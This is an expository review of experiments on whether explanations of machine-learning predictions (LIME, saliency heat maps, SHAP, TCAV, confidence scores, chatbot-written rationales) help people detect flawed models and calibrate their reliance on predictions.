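Ribeiro expected explanations to be most useful for text and images, where people have strong intuitions. He did not know how useful they would be for data such as genomes. The interviewer pointed out that nearly all transactions in fraud detection are legitimate, so a user who sees a random sample of explained predictions may conclude that the model is good without ever seeing how it handles fraud. Ribeiro agreed that this was an important problem and described SP-LIME's selection of examples as only a start.

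### Right and wrong predictions

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people judge single predictions as well as whole models, but none of the people in their experiments had to accept or reject a particular prediction. The experiments therefore didn't measure overreliance or underreliance, and it is not obvious that the explanations would have reduced either.

In the husky experiment, the classifier answered "wolf" for five of the ten photographs and was right about four. It relied on snow each time, so a faithful explanation would highlight snow in all five. A person who rejected every prediction based on snow would catch the one mistake but also reject four correct predictions. To reject only the mistake, she would have to recognise the husky herself, and then she would not need the classifier. The explanations gave participants a good reason not to deploy the model, but no way to tell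 its correct "wolf" predictions from the wrong one.

A wrong prediction can also have a sensible explanation, as in an example Ribeiro discussed in the interview. In a photograph of a dog that seems to be playing an acoustic guitar, Inception identified the instrument as an electric guitar. LIME highlighted a part of it that looks just like part of an electric guitar. Ribeiro said he still trusted the model because he could see it doing sensible things. That is a reasonable view of the model as a whole, but a user who accepted this prediction because of its explanation would have been wrong.

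Ribeiro also thought that doctors would be more likely to act on a recommendation for surgery if the system pointed to a symptom or a similar case than if it gave only a probability of 90%. That would help patients who need surgery but harm those who don't, unless the explanation also helped the doctor see that the recommendation was wrong. The 2016 experiments did not test whether explanations help doctors in this way.

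### Later research with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues put their code and details of the web-page data online, which makes the newsgroup experiments easier to repeat than many others. Much of the later research on LIME has had different aims. In a 2025 survey, Knab and colleagues report that the field still has no best-practice standard for research and evaluation. Many papers start from a known weakness of LIME, propose a new version, and compare it only with the original. Those that include other versions often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because their code is available.

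Many of these papers also include surveys in which participants rate explanations. These ratings can't confirm the 2016 results, because someone may like an explanation and still fail to notice that the classifier is bad.

*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) describes an experiment with comparisons that the husky test lacked. Participants predicted a student's final test grade from other information about the student, with help from an AI. The researchers varied the AI's quality, whether it came with a LIME explanation, and whether that explanation was good or poor. They made sure the poor AI's output looked reasonable, so participants could not dismiss it at a glance. With this design, researchers can check whether explanations reduce trust in a poor AI without also reducing trust in a good one. The experiment does not replicate the husky test,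 because the AI predicted a number rather than a class and the participants had a different task.

In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a 2019 review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues urged AI researchers to report their experiments as fully as psychologists do, including the instructions, measures and any control conditions. They considered tasks such as finding bugs a promising way to evaluate explanations, and the word-removal and husky experiments both used such tasks. But they also wanted researchers to evaluate how well the person and the machine perform together. For the husky classifier, that would have meant asking participants to classify the animals themselves, with and without its help.

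## Experiments in which people judge whether a model is defective

The husky experiment used only a defective classifier. In later experiments, people judged models with and without defects side by side, and some participants saw no explanations.

### Quality testers for dog classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the testers through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of dogs, each with the breed a neural network predicted and a feature attribution drawn as a heat map. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

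The heat maps came from three methods:

- Gradient produces a basic saliency map, which scores each pixel by the effect of a small change to it.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 copies of the photograph with random noise added.
- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's total by its difference from black.

One model was sound. To make another with a spurious signal, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the training photographs so that each breed always appeared in the same scene, such as beagles in a canyon and Great Pyrenees in snow. The testers saw photographs with these backgrounds too, so the model could predict the right breed without recognising a dog.

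| Rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, median | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious model, median | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sound model, mean | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Spurious model, mean | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With Gradient and SmoothGrad, testers rated the spurious model 1.5 to 1.8 points lower on average than the sound one. General suspicion would have lowered both ratings, so the gap suggests that testers could tell the models apart. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the spurious model slightly higher than the sound one. Adebayo and colleagues stress that testers did not convincingly reject the spurious model, and that some would have sold it. This understates how well testers did with Gradient and SmoothGrad.

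Nobody rated the models without heat maps, so we can't be sure the maps made the difference. A tester might have noticed from the photographs alone that every beagle was in a canyon. But with each of the three methods, most testers said the map of the spurious model didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, though the median rating with Integrated Gradients was still 3.

Testers also saw a model trained on random labels, a model whose last layer the researchers had reset to random weights, and a sound model applied to breeds it had never learned. They rejected all three, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The median ratings for the model with random labels were 1 or 2. Anyone who can recognize a pug can reject a model that labels it a beagle, without needing a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on the predictions in tasks where they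 have no expertise.

### Whether the heat maps contained the evidence

In a separate test without people, the same researchers trained a network on birds against a sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that usually went with them. The researchers then scored heat maps from 15 methods, including LIME, by their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the background. The score, called the structural similarity index (SSIM), is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and two scored below 0.1, so most of the maps did highlight the background.

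He and colleagues later trained a similar model on pictures of airplanes on a coast and cats in a bedroom. It classified 97% of such pictures correctly, but only 65% when they swapped the backgrounds. Integrated Gradients highlighted both the airplane and the sky behind it, and its SSIM was 0.25. A variant that combines it with SmoothGrad scored 0.81. The unclear maps from Integrated Gradients might explain why the testers who used it did so badly. Yet in the test with birds and dogs, it had one of the highest scores, 0.70, so a good score doesn't guarantee that people can read the map.

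### Three measures of detection

In the 2020 study, every photograph the testers saw contained the planted signal. But a developer who receives a finished model may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of an engineer whose network detects arthritis in knee X-rays but, without her knowledge, relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images.

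The researchers planted a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. The networks estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded arthritis in knees, or identified dog breeds. The researchers then added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class where they had planted it. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

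They measured how well explanations would reveal the flaw in three ways:

| Measure | Explanation examined | Compared with | Desired similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, images with the signal | An ideal explanation that highlights only the signal | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, images without the signal | The normal model's explanations of the same images | Low |
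| False alarm | Normal model, images with the signal | The spurious model's explanations of the same images | Low |

A high score on the cause-for-concern measure means that the spurious model's explanations of ordinary images look normal, so nothing in them would alert the engineer. For heat maps, the researchers again measured similarity by SSIM. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the ranges for four attribution methods when the signal was a tag:

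| Measure | Bone age | Knee arthritis | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag can check heat maps of tagged images, which will usually highlight it. But this is weak evidence that the model relies on the tag, because the maps may highlight it even when the model ignores it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal model's maps with the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. For dog breeds the similarity was 0.73 to 0.81, almost as high as for the spurious model. With plain gradients it was higher for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71).

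The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which the researchers count as weak similarity, so the spurious model's maps of ordinary images did look different from a normal model's. An engineer would need a normal model for comparison to see that difference, but she has only the one model, and its maps of untagged images can't highlight a tag.

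Heat maps failed on the blurred background even when the signal was known, with scores between 0.13 and 0.35. A heat map marks places in an image, and on the map a blurred background looks much like any other background the model uses.

### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that are not heat maps. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal responses to these images from its responses to others, which gives a direction representing the concept. TCAV then calculates how much the score for a class rises when the responses move in that direction.

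TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for the spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart, so the user has to think of testing for the tag to find it with TCAV.

The remaining method ranks the training images by how much each one influenced the model's error on a new image. If the new image and the highest-ranked training images all have a tag, the engineer has reason to worry. But she will see this only if she picks a tagged image and notices what the highest-ranked images have in common.

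### Ratings with and without a warning

The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier with heat maps from SmoothGrad, with TCAV scores, with influential training images, or with predictions only. They rated how likely they were to recommend it, on the same scale from 1 to 5. The medians were:

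| | No warning, normal model | No warning, spurious model | Warning, normal model | Warning, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. These differences were statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so most participants did not reject the model. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median down to 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works against an unknown signal and only TCAV works against a known one.

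The ratings of the normal model complicate this conclusion. Influential training images lowered people's ratings of both models to 3, making people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the two models one point apart, even without a warning. Among people who saw TCAV, the warning lowered both ratings by a point. This put the spurious model's rating below the middle of the scale, but the difference between the models stayed the same, so by this measure the warning didn't help people tell them apart.

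Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to be conclusive. Among people who had a warning but no explanation, the median rating was higher for the spurious model than for the normal one. The similarity scores are stronger evidence than the ratings that an engineer's existing suspicion of the signal makes a difference.

### Confirming a flaw and discovering one

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a spurious signal can choose the right test to confirm it. Adebayo and colleagues advise her to pick images that contain the signal and ask for explanations of the class she thinks it predicts. If she has no suspicion, she will find the flaw only if the images she looks at happen to contain the signal, the explanation can display it, and she realises that it should not matter.

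Chance alone can defeat her. Suppose that 2% of X-rays have the tag and she examines ten of them. The probability that at least one has a tag is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%.

With 100 X-rays it is 87%, but few people would study 100 heat maps carefully. Some signals are also hard to see in any image. The researchers cite a network that used the type of scanner to help detect hip fractures, which a heat map has no obvious way to show.

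The husky experiment made the model's defect easy to discover, because snow was in every photograph that the model classified as a wolf and LIME greyed out nearly everything else. For the 12 participants who had already mentioned snow or the background, LIME only confirmed a guess.

The 13 others mentioned it only afterwards, so the explanation may have helped them discover it. Prior knowledge therefore can't fully explain why the husky result differs from those of Adebayo and colleagues. People can find a flaw they did not suspect if it is visible and easy to name. The quality testers in 2020 were in a similar position, because every photograph they saw had a planted background. Two of the three kinds of heat map lowered their median to 2.

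The 2022 study also uses "unknown" in two senses. In the cause-for-concern measure, it means that the signal is absent from the images. In the ratings, it means that nobody warned the participants about the signal. An unwarned person who looks at a tagged image has a much better chance of detecting the defect than a warned person who looks only at untagged ones.

Later work has added controls that the husky experiment lacked. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied five images with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. One of the tasks used wolves and huskies. During training, some participants saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw uninformative ones, to test whether any added picture would help by making people pay more attention. People shown uninformative explanations predicted the classifier less accurately than people shown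 none, so a benefit from good explanations is unlikely to come merely from having something extra to look at.

People may also fail to understand an accurate explanation when the signal has no familiar name. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions about artificial time series, where neither expertise nor visual intuition could help. The explanations resembled feature attributions, and their correctness ranged from 55% to 100%. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the decisions much better than chance. Participants did not have to look for a defect, which would also have required them to judge the AI's reasoning.

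### Data scientists and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use tools made for their work. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems with data and models. They then built these problems into a task that used 1994 US census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and the model. Six used an additive model of the kind Caruana had used for pneumonia, which has a graph for each feature. The other five used SHAP, which explains an opaque model by dividing the credit for each prediction among the features according to a formula from game theory. The researchers asked a question about each problem and counted the problem as found if the answer expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more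 tests.

| Problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to suggest improvements | 8 |
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 |
| The same employer listed under three names | 1 |

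On average, participants found about two and a half of the six problems. Most found the two that depend more on general experience than on close reading of a graph. They found the other four in 11 of 44 attempts, although each question pointed to the relevant feature. They were still confident that they understood the graphs (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that the explanations were reasonable (5.0).

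The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the graph of age against income. One participant noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The tool had correctly displayed what the model had learned, but the participant took the display as a reason to believe it. Other participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Some saw the real explanations. Others saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw the rearranged explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated the model favourably, and few expressed suspicion about the model,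 the data or the tool.

Scrambling the names did not change the model, which was about 90% accurate, so a favourable rating was not necessarily wrong. But the participants could not know that. They should have doubted the model if they believed the explanations, or the tool if they found the explanations absurd, yet few did either. The survey also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the tools made people more willing to use the model or just didn't make them less willing.

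Many participants did not understand the graphs. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on the axis meant in explanations of single predictions, and only 1.9% could for the other graphs. People with more experience of machine learning read the graphs more accurately and gave lower ratings for readiness, though Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis. Participants who used the additive model read its graphs more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and had less confidence in the model when the explanations were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for transparent models, but participants did not reject the model even when it was transparent.

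### Searching for flaws nobody suspects

Heat maps and LIME are local methods, so they can expose only flaws that affect the inputs someone chooses to examine. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) contrasts them with global methods, which describe a model's general behaviour. A global method might help an engineer who doesn't know which images to examine.

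*DEXTER* (2025) describes a method that generates pictures and text to explain what an image classifier responds to. For one classifier's "dog sled" class, none of the five most important features included a sled. This finding would give people a reason to investigate the class, even if they had never suspected it. In the paper's human evaluation, 100 crowd workers judged how well the pictures matched the regions that the classifier attended to. They did not decide whether to trust the classifier, and the evaluation did not test whether such a finding would lead people to investigate.

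Software can also suggest flaws to look for. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that lists hypotheses about a classifier's biases, runs experiments on the classifier and revises the list. Its instructions include considering settings, demographic groups, lighting and camera angle, among other things. The agent could turn an unknown flaw into a suspected one, which people can check more easily. They would still have to decide whether the model should use the feature, which, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, takes knowledge of the field.

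In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a human teacher reviews photographs altered by the system, one at a time, and decides whether to add each to the training data or discard it. For comparison, a "random teacher" makes the same choices by chance, to show whether an improvement comes from the teacher's judgement or just from the extra images. The word-removal experiment of 2016 had no such control. Most of the 2025 paper's experiments replace the person with a network trained on data without the spurious signal, so they test how a classifier benefits from good feedback but not how often people would give it.

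## Experiments in which people decide case by case with a model's help

A person who has decided that a model is good enough to use still has to decide what to do with each prediction. To study these decisions, experimenters give people a series of cases, such as apartments to price or reviews to classify, along with a model's predictions, and show explanations to only some of the people. The experimenters usually know the right answers, so they can check whether explanations make people more likely to follow right predictions, wrong ones or both.

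### Pricing apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in total, registering their hypotheses in advance. Their model predicted apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. Because it predicted a number rather than a class, participants could follow a prediction more or less closely instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

All participants saw the same apartments, with the same eight features listed for each, including floor area and the number of bedrooms. Those who had a model also saw the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000. The model used either two of the features or all eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw a black box. Only this presentation differed between the groups with a model, so any difference in their results must have come from it. In the first two experiments, another group priced the apartments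 without a model.

The smaller model was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

The two-feature model with visible weights was the most simulatable of the four versions, meaning that people guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque eight-feature model. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, put the average error in this task at $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone, so people with the model would have done better on average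 by copying it.

In analyses that the researchers had not planned, people who saw the eight-feature model with visible weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors. The model's negative weight for the total number of rooms may have looked like a mistake, but it was negative because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. Like the positive weight for flu vaccination, it was reasonable in context, but a reader could still object to it.

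### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The last apartment in the series was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,516,000. It would have predicted $816,000 with one bathroom, so it added $700,000 for two more bathrooms that the owner of a one-bedroom apartment would hardly need. The eight-feature model's prediction was almost the same.

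This directly tests the idea that people who see the weight for bathrooms can object to it. In the first experiment, however, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who saw a black box. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result. The apartment is fictional, so the estimates can't be compared with a true price, but people without a model valued it lower than people with one.

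| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates first | No |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's prediction | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out unusual apartments | No significant difference |

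In the third experiment, participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about any model. They later saw their own first estimates next to the model's and could revise them. The researchers used these revisions to measure the weight of advice, which was no higher for the small transparent model than for the large opaque one. Describing the eight-feature black box as a human expert instead of a model also made no difference.

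In a pilot, the researchers had collected each estimate just before showing the prediction. People who could see the small model's weights began to price new apartments as the model would, before they saw its predictions. An explanation can therefore influence the first answers that experimenters treat as independent when they measure reliance.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the problem with the odd apartment had disappeared. In the earlier experiments, people who saw the weights may have overlooked the unusual floor plan because they had so many numbers to look at. Participants in those experiments had also guessed the model's prediction just before making their own estimates. Those who saw the weights guessed high, which may have pulled up their own estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

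The fourth experiment separated these possibilities. Participants were not asked to guess the model's predictions. All of them used the two-feature version, and half saw its weights. The researchers reused the odd apartment and added one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Some participants saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

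Without the message, people who saw the weights once again corrected the model less than people who didn't, so anchoring on an earlier guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, people corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. This is what we would expect if too much information had kept people from noticing the third bathroom.

Besides directing people's attention, the message told them that the floor plan should affect their estimates. It could therefore have helped someone who had noticed the third bathroom but assumed that a model with such definite weights had priced it properly. Overload is a plausible cause of the harm, but the experiment is stronger evidence that a simple warning can remove the harm than that overload caused it.

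The researchers designed the odd apartments by looking at the weight for bathrooms and working out where the model would fail. The weights therefore helped specialists who had time to examine the model, but hindered people who had one apartment to price. This fits the view of Ghassemi and her colleagues that explanations are more useful for examining a model than for judging a single case.

### Choosing a model that is no better than people

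Ribeiro was also a member of Bansal's team. They noticed a problem with earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In every one, the model was more accurate than the people, and also more accurate than people who had its help. Their examples include these:

| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
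| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrition of a meal | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In tasks like these, the best simple strategy is to accept every prediction. An explanation that only persuades people to agree will therefore make them more accurate, even if it doesn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues chose test questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, and did not alter its answers. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

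| Task | Questions | Model's accuracy | People's accuracy in a pilot study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 87% |
| Book reviews | 50 | 84% | 85% |
| LSAT | 20 | 65% | 67% |

The researchers recruited 1,626 people and paid them for correct answers. In the review tasks, participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right. The model was right 84% of the time, so copying it was not enough to earn the bonus. After each review, participants learned whether they had been correct.

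Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's prediction and its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the prediction, either for the predicted class only or for both classes in different colours. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote the best short argument they could for each possible answer, so participants read an argument for a wrong answer whenever the model chose one.

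### Accepting more of everything

These were the results for beer reviews:

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People with predictions and confidence | 89% |
| People with predictions, confidence and an explanation of the predicted class | 88% |

In all three tasks, people and the model together were more accurate than either alone. People who saw the model's predictions and confidence were 2.2% more accurate on book reviews and 20.1% more accurate on the LSAT, in relative terms, than people alone. But explanations did not significantly improve on confidence alone in any of the tasks. Explaining both classes made no significant difference, and neither did explaining both only when the model was unsure.

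In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explaining the model's predicted answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The averages don't show this, but separating the cases by whether the model was right does. People who saw these explanations did better on cases the model got right and, on beer reviews and the LSAT, worse on cases it got wrong.

Overreliance can change a lot while accuracy barely changes. In the review tasks, the model classified 42 reviews correctly and eight incorrectly. If an explanation leads someone to accept one more correct prediction and one more incorrect one, her accuracy stays the same and her underreliance falls by only 2.4 percentage points, but her overreliance rises by 12.5.

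Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about them, explanations of the predicted class made people 5% more accurate than confidence alone did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the model's mistakes in this task were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to disregard it. In written comments, 30% of participants in this task said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. One participant wrote that they stopped taking its advice after getting two answers wrong.

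Participants' comments also suggest how the highlights may have misled them. Of those who mentioned using explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said the highlights helped them read faster. Faster reading is useful, but a review can begin with praise and end with a complaint. If the model wrongly labels such a review positive because of the praise, a reader who stops at the highlighted praise will make the same mistake. Only 17 people, or 5%, described using explanations to check the model's reasoning.

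Better explanations were no more effective. In one condition a researcher, rather than LIME, picked the most convincing phrase for each class. For beer reviews, 70% of participants in this condition found the system useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only predictions and confidence. The participants given the researcher's explanations did not make significantly more accurate decisions.

### Confidence scores as the alternative

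Confidence was hard to improve on because it already told people a good deal about when to doubt the model. Bansal and colleagues divided each set of 50 reviews at the median confidence, which was about 89%:

| Model's confidence | Reviews | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Below the median | 25 | 7 | 28% |

A participant who read the cases more carefully when the model was less confident would have given that extra attention to seven of its eight mistakes. Of the 90 people who mentioned using confidence, 27% reported doing something similar, with a threshold below which they distrusted the model. The scores were this informative partly because the researchers had adjusted them on separate data. The language model's original scores were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often it was right.

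In these experiments, explanations added little to a useful confidence score. No group saw the model's predictions without its confidence, so the experiments did not test what explanations would add to a prediction alone.

In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy compared confidence scores with explanations of single predictions in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their participants predicted people's income category with a model's help. Confidence scores helped them adjust their trust to the model's reliability in each case, but explanations did not. Better calibrated trust did not make their decisions more accurate. According to figures quoted by Bansal and colleagues, people alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, so a person who rightly doubted a prediction often had no better answer. People can usually tell for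 themselves whether a review is positive, which may be why the beer and book review tasks left more room for complementary performance.

Both studies used models that could provide only a few highlighted words or weights as explanations. Chatbots based on large language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, which people might find easier to use.

### Puzzles with a chatbot's explanation

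Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles that asked them to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. For some puzzles, Anthropic's chatbot Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied an answer and a written explanation. For others, a neural network trained on such puzzles supplied an answer, with a heat map as the explanation.

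The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing the explanation. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but they became more confident only when they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct student answers was 34% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, the share fell from 65% to 62%, which was not a significant change. The explanations therefore did not increase acceptance of the AI's answers, unlike those in the experiments of Bansal and colleagues.

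The experiment had only 27 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students had also committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation, and may have been reluctant to change it again. They were told at the start that the AI was right about 76% of the time, a figure based on two systems with quite different accuracy (87.9% and 62.5%).

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues avoided the repeated answers by assigning 100 students to five groups. Each student attempted ten hard puzzles, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was always right on six and wrong on four. Students without help got 24.6% right, and those with an AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups shown a bare answer, a written explanation, a heat map, or a list of the probabilities that the AI gave to the eight options.

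The probabilities contained more useful information than students took from them. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer if its most probable option was more than ten percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

### The law-school test again

The third experiment by Cohen and colleagues had a different result. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, again six right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other groups also saw additional information. The table includes two groups from the puzzle experiment for comparison. A student "corrected" a wrong answer by rejecting it and choosing the right option.

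| Task and help | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, Claude's explanations | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, human-written explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, ChatGPT's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

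On the puzzles, students shown Claude's explanations accepted more right answers than those shown probabilities but corrected fewer wrong ones. This resembles the pattern in the LSAT and beer experiments of 2021, although the differences here were not statistically significant and the two groups had different puzzles and different AIs. On the LSAT, students shown ChatGPT's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%.

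The content of the explanations may account for this. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to describe how each of the four options related to the argument in the question, and gave students its text unedited. A student could use the comments on the other options to work out the answer, even if the AI had picked the wrong one. Bansal and colleagues had written the human explanations for their own experiments, as arguments for an option. Logic questions are also written in words, whereas a student must translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes.

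Probabilities were of little use on the LSAT because ChatGPT often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The chatbot stated these figures when asked, and nobody adjusted them. Whether explanations are better than confidence scores therefore depends on the quality of both.

The result needs to be replicated, partly because each group had only 20 students. No group answered the LSAT questions without the AI, so we don't know whether students would have scored lower than 72.5% on their own. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of wrong answers. One of these is probably a copying error, so we can't tell how strong the evidence is that ChatGPT's explanations helped students catch mistakes. Even with these explanations, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

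### Judging predictions about skin lesions

The students had some chance of solving the problem themselves, but people who use a phone app to check a mole usually know much less than the model's developers and don't find out straight away whether the app was right. In the preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) examined how well such users' trust matches a model's performance.

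They recruited 418 people in Britain, with a mix of ages, sexes and regions similar to that of the population. Each participant saw 15 photographs of skin lesions with a fixed set of information:

- a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer,
- a reliability score, which was low if the photograph was unlike those in the training data, and
- a heat map, with an outline of the lesion drawn by an expert.

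The scores could conflict. In one case the melanoma score was 98 but the reliability score was 11, so a careful user should have doubted a prediction that looked almost certain.

Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was. They did not diagnose the lesions themselves, so the study measured trust but not reliance. Everyone saw the same explanations, but groups received different introductions to the system. One group received no examples, others received examples of confident predictions, uncertain predictions or both, and another group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

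Ventura and colleagues expected this last warning to produce the best calibrated trust. People who received it rated their trust at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who received no examples. They may have trusted the model slightly more, despite learning about a weakness, because they also had more information about it in general. Whether their trust was better calibrated depended on which measure of performance the researchers compared it with. For trust in single predictions, the two groups' calibration differed significantly in only three of six comparisons.

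On average, people rated their trust at 70 and estimated accuracy at 72, both close to the share of predictions that were correct in the cases they saw. Ventura and colleagues caution that this apparent good calibration may be a coincidence. The averages also don't show whether people trusted right predictions more than wrong ones.

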